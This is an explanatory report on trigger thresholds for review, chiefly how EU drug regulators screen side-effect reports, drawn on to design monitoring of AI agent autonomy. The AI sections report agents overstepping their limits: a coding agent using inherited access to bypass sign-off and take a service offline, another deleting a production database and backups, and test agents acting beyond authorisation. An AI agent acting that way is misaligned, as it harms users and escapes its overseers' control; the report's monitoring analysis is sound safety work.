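# Trigger thresholds in drug safety, finance and aviation, and their lessons for monitoring AI autonomy

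## What is a trigger threshold, and what would one for AI autonomy watch?

A trigger threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which a specified person or body must review a matter. Drug regulators apply such thresholds to reports of side effects, financial authorities to the growth of credit, and airlines to data recorded in flight. New readings arrive continually, and most need no review. Setting the threshold in advance means that a review doesn't depend on whether someone happens to be worried.

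AI developers now have a similar stream of readings. Their products increasingly work as agents that run commands, edit files, send messages and sometimes spend money on the user's behalf. AI autonomy is how far such a system pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing or approving those steps. Autonomy can rise from one release to the next, so anyone monitoring it needs a rule for which readings deserve attention.

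### The parts of a trigger

Wildlife managers have already done much of the work of taking a trigger apart. Foster, O'Loughlin and colleagues, in *How practitioners integrate decision triggers with existing metrics in conservation monitoring*, define decision triggers as thresholds in monitored variables that tell managers when to step in. The glossary in the NSW Government's *Setting trigger points for evidence-based threatened species management*, an Australian guide, separates the indicator from the trigger point, the trigger point from the action that follows, and all of these from the coordinator who answers for the project. With a review in place of the action, and a baseline added, a trigger has five parts:

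- the indicator, a quantity that someone measures repeatedly to see whether a risk is changing;
- the baseline, the level or trend of the indicator that counts as normal;
- the trigger threshold, the value at which a review becomes compulsory;
- the review itself, meaning the work that a crossing forces;
- the reviewer, the person or body who must carry it out.

A single crossing is an alarm, whether or not anything is wrong.

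Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, has a small working example of a trigger threshold. In its "auto mode", an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The indicator is the number of blocks, the thresholds are three and twenty, and the review is manual approval by the user. The rule has no baseline. The same article reports that at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, and a baseline could start from that figure.

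A missing baseline is a bigger problem when the indicator is noisy, as it is with AI agents, which can act differently each time they are given the same request. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that providers who cannot replay an agent's tool choices and memory updates cannot tell a real shift in behaviour from random variation.

The threshold also has to leave time to act. *A framework for deriving and triggering thresholds for management intervention* (2011), written for natural systems that vary and respond late, works backwards from the harm. Managers set a limit of acceptable change, add a safety margin, project the indicator forward with an uncertainty range, and find the date when the edge of that range meets the margin. From that date they subtract the time the system takes to respond, the time they take to act, and the interval between readings. If that date is twelve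 months away and the three delays are three, four and two months, the trigger has to fire within three months, while the indicator may still look harmless.

### Screening thresholds and gates

A screening threshold only starts an inquiry. The drug stays on the market, or the software stays in use, while somebody finds out what the reading means. A gate stops a release until a stated condition is met.

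HIV screening shows why the difference matters. HealthKnowledge, a public-health teaching resource, gives the example of a test called ELISA that is 99.9% accurate for both infected and uninfected people. In a population of about a million with 1% infected, the test correctly flags 9,990 people and wrongly flags 990. Nobody should be told they have HIV on that evidence alone, so a more exact test, the Western blot, follows each positive result. The false positives from the first test are acceptable because a positive result leads only to another test.

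A gate can tolerate fewer false alarms than a screen, because each one holds up a release that was fine. *Soei* (2026) proposes a set of gates for coding agents, with five levels of autonomy that run from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent earns a level for one class of task when its test results meet the requirements for that level. It drops back automatically when later tests or evidence from live use push a metric past a threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. The design has no operating record yet. Some developers' policies and some laws already attach safeguards to levels of AI capability, but a rule for detecting gradual change could start more modestly, as a screen.

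### Counting false alarms

Three numbers measure how well a threshold sorts readings. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless readings that raise one. Positive predictive value, which reviewers experience most directly in their work, is the share of alarms that turn out to be real problems.

Suppose a developer takes 1,000 readings, of which 10 reflect a real change in autonomy. With 80% sensitivity, the threshold catches 8 of the 10. With a 5% false alarm rate, it also goes off for about 50 of the 990 harmless readings. That makes about 58 alarms, of which 8 are real, so the positive predictive value is about 14%. Most people guess far higher because 80% and 5% both sound good. The value is low because harmless readings outnumber real changes by 99 to 1, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces many more false alarms than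 real ones.

The table compares this case with two others. In the middle row the developer uses a stricter threshold, and in the last row real changes are ten times as common.

| Real changes per 1,000 readings | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | about 50 | about 14% |
| 10 | 60% | 1% | 6 | about 10 | about 38% |
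| 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

The stricter threshold avoids about forty inquiries that would find nothing, but misses two more real changes. Whether that is a good trade depends on the burden of an inquiry and the harm from a missed change, and weighing the two requires a judgement that statistics can't provide. A positive predictive value of 14% means about seven reviews for each real finding, which is manageable if a review takes an hour but not if it takes a month.

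Low predictive value also wears out reviewers, who look less closely at an alarm after clearing many harmless ones. Before it changed Claude Code's default, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each coding session, swapped one routine permission request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. They were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so engineers at work may do better than 13.6%, but those differences don't explain the decline within a session as easily.

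### How autonomy rises without a decision

Testing each new model before release can miss a rise in autonomy, because the model accounts for only part of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as the joint result of the model's behaviour, the product's design and the way users supervise it. Anthropic (2026) measured the product's contribution in its June Economic Index report. On a five-point scale of how much the AI decides for itself, sessions using the company's Sonnet models scored 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and Cowork apps. A new default or integration can therefore raise autonomy while the model stays the same.

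Autonomy can also grow in steps too small to trigger a review. For example, a rule might call for a review whenever unattended running time rises 10% above the previous release. If running time rises 5% with each release, the rule never fires, even though after twelve releases the product runs unattended for 80% longer than it did at the start. A rule that compared each release with a fixed baseline would have fired at the second release.

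Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs grew in a similar way, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic found that the rise was smooth, with no jump when new models launched. The company suggests that growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and steady improvements to the product may have contributed.

Users loosen the controls too. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced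 the same default for most Claude apps. It made this change deliberately and publicly, with test results to support it, but by then many users had already stopped approving each action.

An AI agent's permissions can also extend further than anyone intended. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classes 44 of 695 documented incidents as cases where authority a user had granted for one purpose came to cover others. In one, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division assigned the coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it skip the two-person sign-off that changes to live systems normally need, without anyone having to decide that it could. It took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

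Human checks can also weaken while every setting stays the same. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes people moving from approving each action, to monitoring a stream of actions, to reading a summary afterwards, partly because a system that is usually right makes its overseers complacent and partly because human involvement slows a fast system down. The software developer Willison (2025), commenting on an essay by Johann Rehberger, links this to Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation relaxes a safety rule, sees no bad result, and comes to treat the relaxed rule as normal.

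The autonomy that organisations give AI agents can also fall. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reported on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The 19-point drop may partly reflect who answered. Still, anyone who designed a trigger on the assumption that autonomy only rises would misread a reversal like this.

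### What to measure

Four quantities are plausible indicators of AI autonomy, and people already measure all of them somewhere.

Time worked without human input is the most direct measure. In the Claude Code data, the result depended on the statistic chosen, because the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout and the rise appeared only at the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds. That percentile then fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so a change in who uses a product can look like a change in the product. Faster models also complicate the measure because they finish the same work sooner. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, adds up each user's running time over a day. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees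 at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours, which is possible because they run several agents at once. The study also tracks the size of delegated tasks. The share of individual users who delegated at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in under six months.

The share of actions that nobody approved is a less useful indicator when people approve requests without much review. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that where approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its configuration implies, and it recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Somebody may also be watching an action that nobody approved. Anthropic found that newcomers let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in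 about 20% of sessions and the most experienced users in over 40%, yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The indicator doesn't measure harm either. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

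Breadth of permissions covers what an agent could do, whether or not it has done it. One way to measure it is to count the advance-approval rules in Claude Code, but an incident in the collection by Wang and colleagues shows that such a count can miss some of what an agent could do. A coding agent on a routine task used an access token that a company had issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed its user to destroy live data, and the agent deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

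The last candidate is actions outside the assigned task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 test tasks, each with a list of actions that the user had not authorised. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and permits the agent to consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply there containing sensitive code. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2%. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it did not. The tasks were designed to put pressure on the agent, so 19.2% is not an estimate of everyday behaviour, but a developer could establish a baseline by repeating them on every release. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) covers complaints from real users. Actions beyond the scope of the task made up 7.5% of the reported failures, and consequential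 actions taken without asking made up 4.2%. These shares do not show how often agents fail, because there is no count of the tasks that went well.

The first three are leading indicators, which can move before any harm occurs. Overstepping is a lagging indicator, because it shows up only after the agent has breached a limit. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) instead combines an agent's initiative and its control over decisions into one score, to be monitored while the agent runs. It is easier to set a threshold for a single score, but a fall in one component could hide a rise in the other.

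Drug safety, finance and aviation have each had to decide how large a rise should oblige someone to investigate, and who must do it. Their similarity to AI is an inference, and the inference is different for each field.

European drug regulators screen a large collection of reports about suspected side effects for events that appear more often with one drug than with others. This screening is the precedent for finding rare harms among very many reports. The reports don't include a count of the people who took the drug without harm, and user complaints about agents have the same limitation.

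Financial authorities watch the credit gap, the ratio of private credit to GDP minus its long-run trend, for signs that banks should hold more capital. Banking crises are rare but very costly, so the authorities had to base their threshold on a few past crises. Anyone setting a threshold to guard against a severe AI failure would have to work from similarly few cases.

Airlines run software over data from routine flights and log every value beyond a set limit as an exceedance. Flight data is the closest match to an agent's activity logs, because it records many ordinary operations, which are checked against limits written in advance.

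## How do drug regulators decide that side-effect reports need review?

When doctors or patients in Europe suspect that a medicine has harmed someone, their reports go into EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs for the EU's drug regulators. It held nearly 17.9 million cases by the end of 2025 and received nearly 1.8 million reports that year, according to the EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Regulators can't study every report closely, so they use a statistical screen to pick out pairs of one drug and one event that someone should look into.

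### Why a raw count misleads

Suppose 400 people report a rash after taking drug A and 40 after taking drug B. If ten million people took A and fifty thousand took B, the reporting rate is 40 per million users for A and 800 per million for B, twenty times as high. A regulator can't calculate these rates from the reports alone, because people who take a drug and feel fine don't file reports.

Report counts also rise for reasons unrelated to harm. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) mentions rapid growth in sales after a launch, seasonal vaccination, publicity about an unfounded scare, and duplicate reports of the same case.

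Disproportionality makes up for the missing number of users by comparing an event's share of the reports on one drug with its share of the reports on all other drugs in the database. If rashes make up 0.4% of the reports on one drug and 0.2% of the reports on everything else, the ratio is about two. A popular drug attracts more reports of every kind, so its popularity largely cancels out. The method only works if the reports on other drugs, which serve as the baseline, reflect how often the event happens to patients regardless of what they take.

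### The two-by-two table

For any pair of drug and event, an analyst can sort every case in the database into one of four cells.

| | Event reported | Event not reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug reported | a | b |
| Drug not reported | c | d |

The EMA's routine statistic is the reporting odds ratio, or ROR, as Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*, explain. It divides the odds of the event among reports on the drug by the odds among all the others:

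ROR = (a/b) / (c/d)

A value near 1 means that the event turns up about as often with this drug as with the rest. But a ratio built on four reports is shaky, since a single extra report would raise it by a quarter. The screen therefore uses the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval:

lower bound = exp(ln ROR − 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

An alarm requires a lower bound above 1. Two invented drugs with the same ratio show the effect.

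| | First drug | Second drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 4 | 16 |
| b | 996 | 3,984 |
| c | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| d | 997,000 | 997,000 |
| ROR | about 2.0 | about 2.0 |
| Square root term | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lower bound | about 0.75 | about 1.22 |
| Alarm | no | yes |

For the first drug, ln ROR is 0.694 and 1.96 times the square root is 0.983. The difference is −0.289, so the lower bound is exp(−0.289), or about 0.75. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smallest cell, because 1/4 is far larger than 1/996 or 1/2,000. The second drug has four times as many reports of the event, which halves the square root and raises the lower bound above 1.

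The ratio needed for an alarm therefore depends on the number of reports. With c and d as in the table, three reports of the event raise an alarm only if the ratio is above about 3.1. This threshold falls to about 2.4 with five reports, 1.9 with ten and 1.2 with two hundred. Candore and colleagues give this as the reason for using the lower bound, which takes the amount of evidence into account.

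Regulators also require a minimum number of reports, because the lower bound isn't enough when counts are tiny. If a drug has only 20 reports in total and one of them mentions the event, its ratio is about 26 and its lower bound about 3.5, so one person's report would set off an alarm.

The EMA calls a pair that passes these tests a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is an alarm in the sense used here. It becomes a safety signal only if someone examines the cases and finds information that warrants investigation.

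The baseline can also distort the comparison. If a different drug becomes notorious for the same event and adds 2,000 reports of it, c rises from 2,000 to 4,000. The second drug's ratio then falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and its alarm disappears, though nothing about that drug has changed. Specialists call this masking. One response is to compare a drug only with others for the same disease. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, a pilot study of four drugs, found that for three of them this detected at least as many acknowledged reactions as the usual comparison. For the fourth, the diabetes drug metformin, it missed one of the twelve that the usual comparison had found. A narrow baseline can also hide a side effect shared by every drug in the group, because the ratio is then near 1 for all of them.

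### Three reports or five?

For years the EMA set the minimum at three reports. Slattery and colleagues (2013) tested that threshold using EudraVigilance and an established set of known adverse reactions. For a range of thresholds, they calculated how many of those reactions the screen would have detected, how much sooner an investigation could have started, and how many false positives regulators would have had to handle.

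They used the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides a/(a+b) by c/(c+d). For rare events, the PRR is nearly equal to the ROR. The first drug in the table has a PRR of 1.998 and an ROR of 2.002.

Requiring five reports instead of three cut false positives by 25% but also lost 12% of the true signals that the screen had detected early. Setting a higher threshold for the lower bound also cut false positives, but it substantially reduced sensitivity.

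Whether 25% for 12% is a good trade depends on how many false positives there were to begin with. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) gives some idea, from an earlier test of the three-report screen on past data for 191 products. Regulators had added 405 important reactions to those products' official information between September 2003 and March 2007. The screen would have flagged 217 of them before the established methods did, by an average of 2.45 years. It would have flagged 79 later and missed 109. It also produced 1,561 alarms that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each early detection.

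Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate. At 7.2 evaluations per early detection, 100 early detections come with about 620 fruitless evaluations. The five-report rule would reduce the fruitless evaluations to about 465 and the early detections to 88, so it would avoid about 13 fruitless evaluations for each early detection lost.

Later figures from EMA staff make the stricter minimum look even better. Candore and colleagues compared the two minimums for medicines authorised across the EU. They counted an alarm as true if the event appeared in the product's official list of side effects.

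| Minimum reports | Alarms | True | False | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 46,309 | 4,577 | 41,732 | 12.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 30,483 | 4,143 | 26,340 | 11.2% | 13.6% |

Here the stricter rule removed about 35 false alarms for every true one. The results were less favourable in the pilot study of four drugs, where the stricter count missed between 5% and 20% of acknowledged reactions.

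The low sensitivity of 11% mostly reflects the reference list. About 81% of the listed reactions had never appeared in a spontaneous report to EudraVigilance, so no threshold could have found them. Among the reactions with at least one report, the five-report rule caught 57%. The false alarms may include a few real but unrecognised side effects. To check, two experienced assessors independently reviewed 40 of those with the highest ratios and found no potential signal.

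The positive predictive value overstates the screen's usefulness because many of the listed reactions were already known from clinical trials. When Candore and colleagues counted only reactions identified or confirmed after a drug went on sale, which the screen is meant to find, the five-report rule had a positive predictive value of 4.2%, or about 24 alarms for each such reaction.

### Why a higher count costs less than a higher ratio

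A real side effect with only three or four reports fails the five-report test. If the drug goes on causing the event, more reports will probably arrive and the drug-event pair will pass later. So a higher minimum count mostly delays the detection of real side effects. It also removes the pairs that chance and duplicate reports distort most.

Setting a higher threshold for the ratio can permanently prevent a side effect from being flagged. The European Medicines Agency says that disproportionality correlates with relative risk, which is how many times more likely the event is in people who take the drug. A drug that makes heart attacks 1.5 times as likely will tend to have a ratio of perhaps 1.5. The lower bound is always below the ratio, so if the rule required a lower bound of 2, a drug with that ratio would never be flagged, however many reports came in. Yet a 50% rise in heart attacks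 could harm many people if the drug is widely used. The agency therefore advises keeping the threshold for the lower bound at 1 and using the number of reports to limit false positives.

Delay still puts patients at risk, since they keep taking the drug in the meantime. The risk is greatest with a new drug, because doctors know least about it. Slattery and colleagues suggested applying the five-report rule at first only to products with a well-established safety profile.

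### Fitting the threshold to the reviewers and the database

Statisticians have proposed many measures of disproportionality, but the choice among them matters less than the choice of thresholds. In *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance*, Candore (2016) compared fifteen rules built on several statistics, averaging each rule's results over a number of databases. No rule did best on both sensitivity and positive predictive value. Changing the thresholds affected the results much more than changing the statistic, and with suitable thresholds, the reporting odds ratio (ROR) could approximate every other method. Candore concluded that regulators should choose a statistic mainly for how easy it is to run and interpret.

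How low regulators can set the thresholds depends on how many alarms their staff can review. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) warns that very low thresholds produce unmanageable numbers of alarms, which distract assessors from the real adverse reactions among them. A threshold that is too low can therefore delay the discovery of a harm, as can one that is too high. The EMA's signal team reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025.

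Another way to respect that limit is to fix the number of reviews. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2012) describes ranking all pairs by the size of their risk estimates and reviewing only the top R, where R is however many the team can handle. But whether a pair gets reviewed depends on how many others rank above it, so the same evidence could lead to a review in a quiet month but not in a busy one.

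The agency also advises every organisation to test its screen on the database it will use, and to repeat the test as the database changes. Results differ between databases, apparently because they cover different ranges of products, and can shift within one database as it grows. Since November 2017 drug companies and national regulators have had to send the EMA non-serious reports from within the European Economic Area as well as serious ones. Candore and colleagues found that including non-serious reports raised the number of alarms by 5.5%. When they replaced these reports with the same number of artificial ones, made by shuffling the drugs and events at random, alarms still rose by 4.4%. Most of the increase therefore came from the number of added reports rather than their content. The genuine reports did contain some information, since sensitivity rose from 10.8% to 11.2% with them and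 only to 10.9% with the shuffled ones.

Candore reports that positive predictive value falls the longer a product has been on the market. One likely reason is that regulators find the strong side effects early, leaving mostly noise. Another is that old drugs accumulate so many reports that even a ratio of 1.2 can pass. The EMA responded by keeping the three-report minimum for medicines on its additional monitoring list, which covers many new products, and requiring five for the rest.

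That change was part of a larger revision of the screen. In Candore's before-and-after comparison, the number of highlighted pairs fell by 44%, from 134,396 to 74,707, while validated signals rose from three to seven. The drop in workload is clear, and there was no obvious loss in detection, but there were too few validated signals to show that the new screen finds more real problems.

### The criteria the EMA uses

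As Candore and colleagues set them out, the EMA's routine rules raise an alarm for a pair of drug and event when all of the following hold in at least one of five regions (Europe, North America, Japan, the rest of Asia, and the rest of the world):

- the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval of the ROR is greater than 1;
- there are at least three cases for a drug on the additional monitoring list, or at least five for any other drug;
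- the event is on the EMA's list of important medical events.

The last condition keeps assessors from spending time on minor complaints. The EMA splits the calculation by region because reporting habits differ around the world, and separate calculations for subgroups have improved both sensitivity and positive predictive value in large databases. It excludes cases from litigation from the calculation, though assessors can still read them when evaluating a signal. It uses a lower minimum count for children because fewer reports concern them.

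The European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *Signal management* still refers users to the agency's guidance on screening EudraVigilance. In December 2025 the EMA began moving to new software, which still generates the screening reports that assessors use. The EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) scheduled an update of the wider guideline on signal management for the second quarter of 2026. The legal change behind that update concerns what drug companies must monitor and notify, not the statistical thresholds.

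### Events that skip the statistics

Some medical events are so often caused by medicines that a regulator shouldn't wait for a ratio before reviewing reports of them. The EMA keeps a list of these "designated medical events", and its assessors review reports of them regardless of the statistics. According to *EMA releases list of medical events*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the list had 62 entries when the EMA published it. They included anaphylactic shock, liver failure, blindness and ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance.

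The argument for the list rests on prior probability. A headache has many possible causes, so a few reports of headache are little evidence against any one drug. If medicines cause most cases of a rare condition, even a single report is fair evidence against the drugs the patient was taking. The list leaves out both conditions that are common in the general population and concerns specific to one product.

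In Candore's figures, the list on its own had a positive predictive value of 15.4%, about the same as the 15.3% for the five-report rule. Its sensitivity was lower, at 19.1% against 35.6%, as expected of a short list. Of the pairs that the list flagged and the five-report rule did not, 14.2% were real adverse reactions. Using the list as well therefore catches reactions that the rule misses, while wasting about the same share of assessors' time.

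Seriousness alone is a much poorer guide. The EMA also highlights reports of important medical events in which the patient died, a criterion with a positive predictive value of 5.4%. Among pairs that the five-report rule hadn't flagged, the value fell to 2.4%. People who take medicines are often ill, and some die of the illness. The agency accepts this rate of false alarms because the harm would be grave if the drug were responsible.

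### Few reports and repeated looks

A minimum count of five reports excludes a drug-event pair with four but takes the ratio for a pair with five at face value. Bayesian methods adjust for small numbers more gradually. They start by assuming that the drug and the event are unrelated, and move away from that assumption only as far as the reports justify. This pulls, or "shrinks", ratios based on few reports towards 1.

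A common version compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if the drug and the side effect were unrelated, after adding one half to each. One report where 0.1 was expected gives a raw ratio of 10, but an adjusted ratio of 1.5/0.6, or 2.5. With 100 reports where 10 were expected, the adjustment only lowers the ratio from 10 to 100.5/10.5, or about 9.6. The base-2 logarithm of the adjusted ratio is called the "information component". The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala raises an alarm when the lower end of the information component's 95% interval is above zero, according to *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase*.

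Some researchers require several of these statistics to agree. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs*, a 2026 study of a group of multiple sclerosis drugs, counted a signal only when two ordinary ratios and two Bayesian measures all passed their thresholds. The aim was to limit the chance findings that come from testing many pairs. Among 100,000 unrelated pairs with enough reports for the formula to be reliable, about 2,500 (2.5%) would have a lower bound above 1 by chance. But all four measures use the same counts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent tests would be.

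Testing the same drug and side effect repeatedly as data accumulate makes a false alarm more likely. If a vaccine is harmless, one test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. With five evenly spaced tests the chance is about 14%, and with twenty it is about 25%. Vaccine safety teams can't wait and test only once at the end, because a campaign may reach millions of people within weeks.

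Sequential tests correct for the extra false alarms that come from checking the data repeatedly. At each look, the analyst compares the number of cases after vaccination with the number expected from background rates, and calculates how much better a raised risk explains the data than no added risk does. The test signals a possible problem only when that figure passes a critical value, set in advance to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole series of looks at 5%. This value has to be stricter than for a single test, so detecting a real problem takes somewhat more evidence. *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare* (Arnaud, 2017) includes sequential testing among the approaches that researchers have proposed for healthcare databases. Unlike a collection of spontaneous reports, these databases can record everyone who received the vaccine, so analysts can calculate an expected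 number of cases.

The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) criteria for EudraVigilance don't include this kind of correction, although the agency produces new screening reports for each substance every one, three or six months. The agency's *EVDAS training for Marketing Authorisation Holders* recommended a check every two weeks for drugs on the additional monitoring list. The extra false alarms are tolerable because a flag leads to further review and doesn't by itself decide what happens to the drug.

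Even frequent screening can miss a sudden change, because the ratio uses all the reports received so far. Suppose a drug has had ten reports of an event every month for five years, and then a faulty batch raises one month's count to twenty. The cumulative total is less than 2% higher than it would have been, so the ratio hardly moves. To detect such problems, which include manufacturing faults, spreading abuse and new unapproved uses, the European Medicines Agency suggests also tracking changes in how often reports arrive. It adds that few studies have tested how well this works, and that anyone who adopts it should keep checking the results.

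## What does a drug safety signal set in motion, and how often does it matter?

An alarm from the EudraVigilance screen is a highlighted line in a computer-generated summary. Someone then has to read the reports behind it and decide whether they warrant further investigation. If they do, the matter can reach the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, the EMA's expert committee on the safety of medicines. The committee can recommend anything from a new line in the package leaflet to a formal review of whether a medicine should stay on sale.

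### From alarm to recommendation

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) divides signal management into six steps, and EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) uses the same six.

| Step | What someone has to decide | Who decides | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Does anything in the data deserve a closer look? | The EMA, a national regulator or the company | A check at least every six months |
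| Validation | Is there enough evidence of a new or changed risk to justify more analysis? | Whoever found the signal | Depends on urgency |
| Confirmation | Should the committee discuss it? | The committee member responsible for the drug, or the lead country | 30 days |
| Prioritisation | Does it need a full assessment, and how soon? | The committee | At a committee meeting |
| Assessment | Is the drug causing the event, or has a known risk changed? | The committee, with one member leading | Usually two months for the company to send data, then 60 days |
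| Recommendation | What should happen now? | The committee | At the meeting that ends each round |

The EMA leads the screening for any substance in at least one product with an EU-wide licence. For other substances, the member states can appoint a lead country to do the work on everyone's behalf.

At validation, an assessor reads the individual cases, checks whether the official product information already lists the reaction, and removes duplicate reports. The assessor also looks for cases where the timing fits and nothing else explains the event. A case counts for more if the symptoms stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when the patient took it again. Disproportionality is one of many considerations, so an assessor may drop a drug-reaction pair with a high ratio or pursue one that triggered no statistical alert.

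Confirmation is a quick check by a second person. For a medicine with an EU-wide licence, that person is the rapporteur, the committee member responsible for the product. The rapporteur can decline, for instance, if another procedure is already dealing with the matter or if little new evidence has come in since the last review. Two rules make it harder to drop a signal than to pass it on. A rapporteur who declines must give a written reason to the EMA and the rest of the committee, and when a signal involves several rapporteurs, confirmation by one is enough.

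The committee then decides how urgent the signal is, based on how severe the reaction is, how many people take the drug, and what would happen to them if they stopped. It can also widen the inquiry to every drug in the same class. If it needs more data, it usually asks the company that first developed the drug, which is likely to hold the most, to review all the relevant reports, trials and literature. Some signals need several rounds of data. At the standard pace, a signal that needs only one takes about five months from validation to recommendation, plus any wait for a meeting.

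Five months is too long for some problems, so there is a faster route. A company that learns of a safety issue needing urgent attention must notify regulators within three working days. The EMA asks companies to use this route only for urgent issues, because less pressing notices would overload it. Regulators also have a rapid alert system for matters that can't wait for the next meeting.

After assessing a signal, the committee can leave the drug under routine monitoring or ask for more data or a new study. It can also recommend a change to the product information, a warning letter to doctors, an inspection of the company, or a referral, which is a formal EU-wide review of a medicine's benefits and risks. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also lists urgent safety restrictions as a possible outcome. Companies must act directly on requests for data, but a second EMA committee, which meets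 about two weeks later, must first endorse any change to the product information of a medicine with an EU-wide licence.

### The chikungunya vaccine

Ixchiq, a live vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, shows how the steps can speed up. By early May 2025, regulators had received reports of 17 people worldwide, aged 62 to 89, who had become seriously ill after vaccination, two of whom had died. Because the vaccine has an EU-wide licence, its rapporteur was responsible for confirming the signal. The committee took it up as a signal of adverse events requiring hospitalisation in elderly patients. According to the European Medicines Agency, analysis of EudraVigilance was central to the assessment.

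The European Commission triggered a referral. In May, during the review, the committee temporarily barred the vaccine for people aged 65 and over. Regulators can impose protective measures like this before they finish assessing a signal. In July the committee lifted the age limit but advised using the vaccine, at any age, only where the risk of chikungunya is significant and after weighing the benefits and risks for the individual. The referral took about two months. American regulators went further and suspended the vaccine's licence in August.

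The referral also shows that a restriction doesn't always prove an alarm was right. The May restriction was a precaution, and the committee withdrew it after looking at more evidence. The alarm still led to a lasting change in the vaccine's terms of use.

### What came of the signals in 2025

Few alarms get as far as that one did. The European Medicines Agency's figures for 2025 show where the rest stopped.

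| Stage in 2025 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Reports of suspected side effects processed | 1,765,581 |
| Statistical summaries produced | 14,555, on 2,799 substances |
| Potential signals that the EMA reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Of these, closed without validation | 894 (74%) |
| Kept under observation | 99 (8%) |
| Still under review | 175 (15%) |
| Validated and assessed by the committee | 33 (3%) |

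The rows don't form a strict funnel. The summaries also draw on reports from earlier years, and many went to national regulators rather than to the EMA's own team. Only 68% of the 1,201 potential signals came from screening EudraVigilance, while 27% came from the scientific literature and 4% from other regulators.

A file is closed without validation when the evidence at the time is too thin, and the same pair can come back if more reports arrive. The 894 closures therefore include false alarms, but may also include a few real side effects that nobody could yet recognise.

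National regulators validated another 27 signals, so the committee assessed 60 in all. It recommended new product information for 26 of them and found routine monitoring sufficient for 12. One, the chikungunya signal, led to a referral. The remaining 21 were unresolved at the end of the year. Of the 39 settled signals, 27 (69%) had led to regulatory action.

That rate is high only because the earlier steps had removed so many candidates. If the EMA's 33 signals turn out like the ones already settled, about 23 will lead to some action, or roughly one for every fifty detailed reviews. Unlike the committee, the EMA's assessors spend most of their time on signals that lead to no action.

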